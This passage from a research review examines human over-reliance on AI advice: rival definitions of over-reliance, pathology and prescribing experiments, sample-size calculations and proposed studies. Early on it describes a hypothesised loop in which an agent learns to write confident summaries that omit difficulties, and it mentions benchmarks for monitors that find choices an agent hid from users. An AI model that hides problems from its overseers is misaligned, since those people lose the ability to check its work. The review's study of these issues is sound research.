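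| Plant known errors in the agent's work | This would measure how many errors people catch, but may not help them catch more |
| Track whether people ask for more information when the stakes rise | A new proposal, for which Mitchell and colleagues report no test |

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that poor supervision could make agents harder to supervise. If developers train an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that leave out the difficulties. This feedback loop is plausible, but they present it as a possibility that no one has yet demonstrated.

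Other proposals would focus people's attention on the actions that could do the most harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people can't approve every action in a long chain, and recommends that they make decisions at set points, based on how risky and reversible each action is. For example, an agent might search and draft freely but stop before it sends a payment or deletes a file.

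Unlike confidence scores, this doesn't rely on the agent to detect its own errors. A payment can get the same scrutiny whether the agent is 60% or 99% confident. But the person approving it still needs to see the evidence behind it, including any guess the agent made ten steps earlier. Otherwise they may carefully confirm that the agent is paying the amount it calculated without noticing that the calculation was wrong.

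Software might find that guess for them. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) provides a benchmark for monitors that search an agent's record for important choices it didn't show the user and locate the evidence for them. It tests how well the monitors find those choices, not whether people then make better decisions. A monitor would also be an automated aid, so a user who reads only its report could miss errors that the monitor missed.

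## Why the studies disagree and what they leave unmeasured

Whether a remedy seems to work depends a good deal on what researchers measure. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, cognitive forcing made people accept fewer wrong suggestions but barely changed how many questions they got right. Two reviewers could read these results correctly and still disagree about whether the remedy worked.

### Rival definitions of over-reliance

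*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes several common measures. "Switch fraction" is how often people change their first answer to match the aid's, and "weight of advice" is how far they move a numerical estimate towards the aid's. Neither depends on whether the advice was right. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 measured accuracy and 13 measured over-reliance, but only eight measured under-reliance. About five compared people's accuracy with and without advice.

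Researchers also disagree about what over-reliance is. Raees and Papangelis distinguish three views. The traditional view considers only the advice and the final answer. The appropriateness view leaves out cases where the person's first answer and the advice were both right or both wrong, because these don't show whether the person could tell good advice from bad. The dominance view covers every case and asks whether the aid's influence was beneficial or detrimental. When the advice is wrong, they classify the same behaviour like this:

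| First answer | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |

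The choice of measure can determine whether a remedy appears to work. Suppose people answer 100 yes-or-no questions on which the aid is wrong. At first they get 50 right by themselves, but they abandon 20 of those answers after seeing the advice and never correct the other 50. A course in the subject raises their correct first answers to 70, of which they abandon 28. On the traditional view, over-reliance has fallen from 70% to 58%, because people who know the subject better start with fewer wrong answers. On the appropriateness view, over-reliance has not changed, because people still abandon 40% of their correct first answers after seeing bad advice.

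Studies sometimes use two names for the same measure. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) points out that in its task, which had two possible answers and fixed advice, "appropriate reliance" was equivalent to the accuracy of the person and the AI together.

### Three answers from one pathology experiment

In the tumour-cell experiment mentioned earlier, *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested whether time pressure worsens automation bias. The 28 experts, most with over 15 years' experience, judged 20 tissue images without help, then judged them again two weeks later with an AI's estimates. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second limit.

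The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the threshold for a type of DNA test. They recorded automation bias when an expert had been right alone but gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong one from the AI. This happened in 38 of the 560 aided estimates, or about 7%.

| | No time pressure | Time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Correct first answers abandoned after wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
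| Average error in those cases, in percentage points | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Weight given to the AI's estimate, from 0 to 1 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Average error over all images without AI | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error over all images with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |

One could report from these figures that time pressure left automation bias unchanged, that it made experts lean more on the AI, or that it made the AI more useful. Only the increase in the weight experts gave the AI is statistically significant. The AI reduced the average error by 1.8 points without the countdown and 3.1 points with it, but that difference could easily be chance. Rosbach and colleagues did not test the larger errors in the second row for significance. The averages and standard deviations for those errors give a *t* value of about 1.35 if every case is independent, which is well short of significance.

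Giving the AI more weight is not necessarily a mistake. An expert who first says 20%, sees the AI's estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has given the AI's estimate a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that moving about halfway toward advice is generally rational when the advice is independent and well intentioned.

The 7% rate is also hard to interpret because it is a share of all 560 estimates, including many where this kind of error was impossible because the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. If the error was possible in only 120 estimates, for example, the experts abandoned correct answers in 32% of them. Rosbach and colleagues take the similarity between their rate and the 6% to 11% in Goddard's review as a sign that the bias is fairly robust across medical specialties. But an aid that fails more often will produce a higher rate, even if people are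 just as likely to be misled by each failure.

The 25% threshold also classifies some changes oddly. If the true figure is 30%, an expert who moves from 26% to 24% after wrong advice counts as biased, while one who follows the AI from 30% to 80% does not. People who estimate the same image twice also do not always give the same answer, so a comparison group that did the second round without AI would have shown how many of the 38 changes came from ordinary inconsistency.

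### Baselines and error rates

Comparing a remedy with unaided performance, as well as with ordinary AI advice, can change how effective it looks. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested selective prediction, in which an AI withholds its advice when it is too uncertain. On cases where the AI was wrong, clinicians made the right treatment decision 50% of the time with ordinary AI advice, 55% with selective prediction and 62% without AI. Selective prediction therefore recovered only five of the 12 percentage points lost with ordinary advice.

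The same clinicians wrongly chose treatment in 40% of the relevant cases when working alone, 55% with AI and 41% with selective prediction. By that measure, selective prediction removed almost all of the harm from AI. But it also made clinicians more likely to miss people who needed treatment, and whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on the treatment and the disease. The confidence intervals for accuracy are wide (40% to 69% with selective prediction), so it is uncertain how much accuracy recovered.

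The aid's error rate matters just as much. A remedy might cut people's acceptance of the aid's wrong answers from 60% to 40%, but make them reject five more of every 100 right answers. On yes-or-no questions, its effect on their accuracy then depends on how often the aid is right.

| Share of advice that is right | Gain on wrong advice, in points | Loss on right advice, in points | Change in accuracy, in points |
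|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10.0 | 2.5 | +7.5 |
| 80% | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 95% | 1.0 | 4.75 | −3.75 |

Experimenters like aids that fail often because each failure provides data. The aid was wrong in half the cases in Schlicker and colleagues' experiment, and in half the e-prescribing scenarios that had alerts. A remedy that does well in such experiments could still make doctors less accurate when they use an aid that fails less often.

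Highly accurate aids tend to increase automation bias, so when a remedy is tested with an unreliable aid, the bias it has to correct may be weaker than it would be at work. The table doesn't reflect this effect because it is also based on the assumption that people respond to each error in the same way, however rare errors are.

### Who takes part and what they can lose

Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, asked why some experiments on AI advice with explanations find automation bias and others don't. They counted nine studies that found it and four that didn't, then compared the studies' participants and tasks.

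| Participants and task | Found the bias | Did not find it |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers, on tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge | 5 | 0 |
| Domain experts, on tasks unlike their own work | 2 | 0 |
| Domain experts, on tasks like their own work | 3, with much weaker evidence | 4 |

The tally is unreliable because the list of nine studies includes one twice, while the breakdown names ten. Still, all four negative results come from experts doing familiar work. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the bias in earlier studies may have come from participants who had no incentive to review the advice properly. Online workers often try to finish as many tasks as possible, and a participant judging whether a stranger will reoffend loses nothing by being wrong.

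This reading is plausible, but the studies of experts and those of online workers also differed in other ways. Most of the studies that found the bias asked people to predict the future, which is harder than judging the present and may make people rely more on the AI. Task complexity could also explain the pattern, but only one study reported it. The experts may have rejected wrong advice because they knew the answer, not because they cared more about it. If the four studies that found no bias were small, as studies of experts often are, they may have missed a bias that was there.

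Expertise and familiar work don't fully remove the bias. Rosbach's participants were doing a routine part of their job and still abandoned some correct answers. More experienced participants gave the AI less weight, about 0.06 less on the 0-to-1 scale for each higher experience category. Rosbach and colleagues point out that this could also lead experienced people to underuse accurate advice.

Researchers can vary payment more easily than expertise. Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, reviewed 97 studies of online workers making decisions with AI. Of the 88 that described their payments, 41 mentioned a base payment but no bonus. A worker on flat pay earns the same whether an answer is right or wrong. Under the earlier cost-benefit calculation, that worker loses almost nothing from an error, so almost no check is worth the effort. Kaur and colleagues warn that money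 may then influence people's behaviour more than the apparent stakes of the decision.

But low stakes can't explain everything. Kahn's cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, although they received course credit worth only 0.1% of the available points for completing the survey, however well they did. They may have taken the task seriously because they expected to do something like it in their careers. Researchers could separate the effects of stakes and skill by having doctors work on cases from both their own specialty and an unfamiliar one, and randomly choosing which doctors earn a reward for accuracy.

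### How many people a test needs

Some of the disagreement may come from chance alone. Suppose that 60% of people follow a wrong recommendation, and a remedy really does cut this to 40%. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting such an effect. If each person receives one wrong recommendation, the number needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

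Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold, and 0.84 corresponds to the 80% chance of detection. The result is 7.84 × 0.48 / 0.04, or about 95 people per group. Many experiments on automation bias have had far fewer.

| People in each group | Chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 40% | Example of a similar group size |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 17% | Bahner, Hüper and Manzey's experiment on practice with false diagnoses |
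| 24 | 29% | Schlicker and colleagues' experiment on answering first |
| 77 | 72% | Four equal groups in a study of 309 people, the average in Raees and Papangelis's review |
| 95 | 80% | |

The table shows why a non-significant result from a small study doesn't mean that a remedy failed. Suppose 14 of 24 people follow the wrong advice without the remedy and 11 of 24 follow it with the remedy. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 41-percentage-point fall in errors to a 16-point rise, so the difference is not significant and a hospital could learn almost nothing from it. The table's figures are not the named experiments' actual chances of detecting an effect, because those experiments measured other outcomes and tested each person several times.

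If ten teams each tested this remedy with 24 people per group, only about three would report a significant improvement. Those three would also overstate the benefit, because the true effect is 20 points and a difference has to be about 28 points to reach significance with groups of that size. A reviewer might then look for differences between the tasks or participants to explain a disagreement that was only due to chance.

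Harm is even harder to detect. If the remedy raises the rejection of right advice from 5% to 10%, and each person receives one right recommendation, researchers would need about 430 people per group to have the same chance of detecting the change. People usually receive many right recommendations, which helps. But a study just large enough to show the fall in over-reliance can easily miss a rise in under-reliance that cancels it.

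Researchers can also give each person several wrong recommendations. With four per person and a correlation of 0.3 between one person's responses, they would need about 45 people per group instead of 95. But people learn from the first error they notice, as the students in Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey's experiment seem to have done, so an average over several failures partly measures how people behave once they distrust the aid.

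### Questions for further experiments

The learning effect matters most when errors are rare. To test whether a remedy still helps when an aid is wrong once in 100 cases, researchers could recruit two groups of 95 people and give each person 100 cases, with the aid wrong in one of them. The 19,000 judgements would take about 317 hours at a minute each, which is expensive but feasible. The study would show what people do the first time a usually reliable aid fails.

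Researchers also need to know whether the benefits last for months. Raees and Papangelis found that most studies measure one-off interactions and that few examine how reliance changes over time. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a longer experiment, which followed 1,364 people for three weeks, including a comparison group with no AI. The experiment measured whether people wanted advice from AI or from those close to them, not whether they accepted wrong advice. A similar study could train people to use an aid and then give them a wrong recommendation in the first week, the third month and the sixth month.

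The Berlin experiments suggest that training may not transfer to new kinds of error. A stronger test would train one group with misses, another with false diagnoses and a third with an aid that never fails. All three groups would then face both kinds of error and a new kind that none of them had practised with.

The studies don't show which remedy gives the most benefit for the time it takes. Skitka compared training, prompts and a second person in one experiment, but most trials of explanations, practice and cognitive forcing used different tasks, so their results can't be ranked. A direct comparison would also have to count time. If answering before seeing the aid's advice adds 20 seconds to each case, then after 180 cases it has taken as long as an hour of practice. A doctor who uses an aid every day would soon reach that number.

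A language model's answer can be partly right, but *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that earlier research mostly used multiple-choice decisions with right and wrong options. Someone who edits a model's summary of a patient's notes may correct one false statement and leave another. Researchers could count the false statements left in the finished summary and the true ones the person removed, and compare both with a summary written unaided.

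Hospitals care most about what happens to patients. Researchers have run workplace experiments on AI advice, such as the field experiment on investment decisions by Yang, Bauer, Li and Hinz that *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites. A hospital could test a remedy for automation bias by introducing it on randomly chosen wards and counting the harmful prescriptions that reach patients, the correct alerts that doctors override and the time they spend. It couldn't deliberately give doctors dangerous advice unless someone was certain to intercept the prescription, so it might have to wait a long time for enough errors to occur naturally.

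### An experiment to separate the accounts

Testing Lyell and Coiera's argument also requires an experiment that makes an aid harder to check without making the task itself harder. Vasconcelos and colleagues came close with their mazes, where the same route was easier to check as a highlighted line than as written directions. A medical version of this experiment could help show whether people weigh the effort of a check against its benefit, skip checks by habit, or look at the evidence without taking it in.

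Final-year medical students could work through 20 prescribing scenarios. In each one, software would recommend giving or withholding one medicine. The researchers would truthfully tell the students that the software is right 95% of the time. The one wrong recommendation would come at a random point in the second half, after the students had grown used to the software.

For half of the students, each recommendation would come with a link to the passage in the drug reference that settles the question. The others would search the reference for the same passage. Another group would do all 20 scenarios unaided. The link would appear only with the recommendation, so the scenarios would be equally difficult for anyone working without the software. The researchers would also randomly offer a few pence or a few pounds for each right decision, and they would record which passages students opened.

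These illustrative figures show how often students would follow the wrong recommendation under each account.

| | Search, small reward | Search, large reward | Link, small reward | Link, large reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students weigh effort against benefit | 60% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Students avoid effort by habit | 60% | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Students look but don't see | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

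If students weigh effort against benefit, a large reward should matter mainly when checking is hard, because the link makes checking worthwhile even for a small reward. If they avoid effort by habit, only the link should help. If they look at the passage without taking it in, the link should lead more of them to open it but should not reduce the number who follow the wrong advice. Students' responses to the 19 correct recommendations would show whether the link or the reward also made them reject good advice.

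About 95 students per group would be enough to detect the effect of the reward on those who have to search. Showing that the reward matters less with the link requires comparing two differences, which needs about 189 students per group, or 756 in the four groups with software. An unaided group of the same size would bring the total to 945, nearly eight times as many as took part in the e-prescribing experiment, so several medical schools would probably have to run the study together.

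The results might fall between these patterns, since some students may weigh the benefit of checking while others act from habit. A few pounds is also a poor substitute for responsibility for a patient, so if the large reward had no effect, the researchers would need to repeat the experiment with higher stakes before concluding that students don't weigh that benefit.
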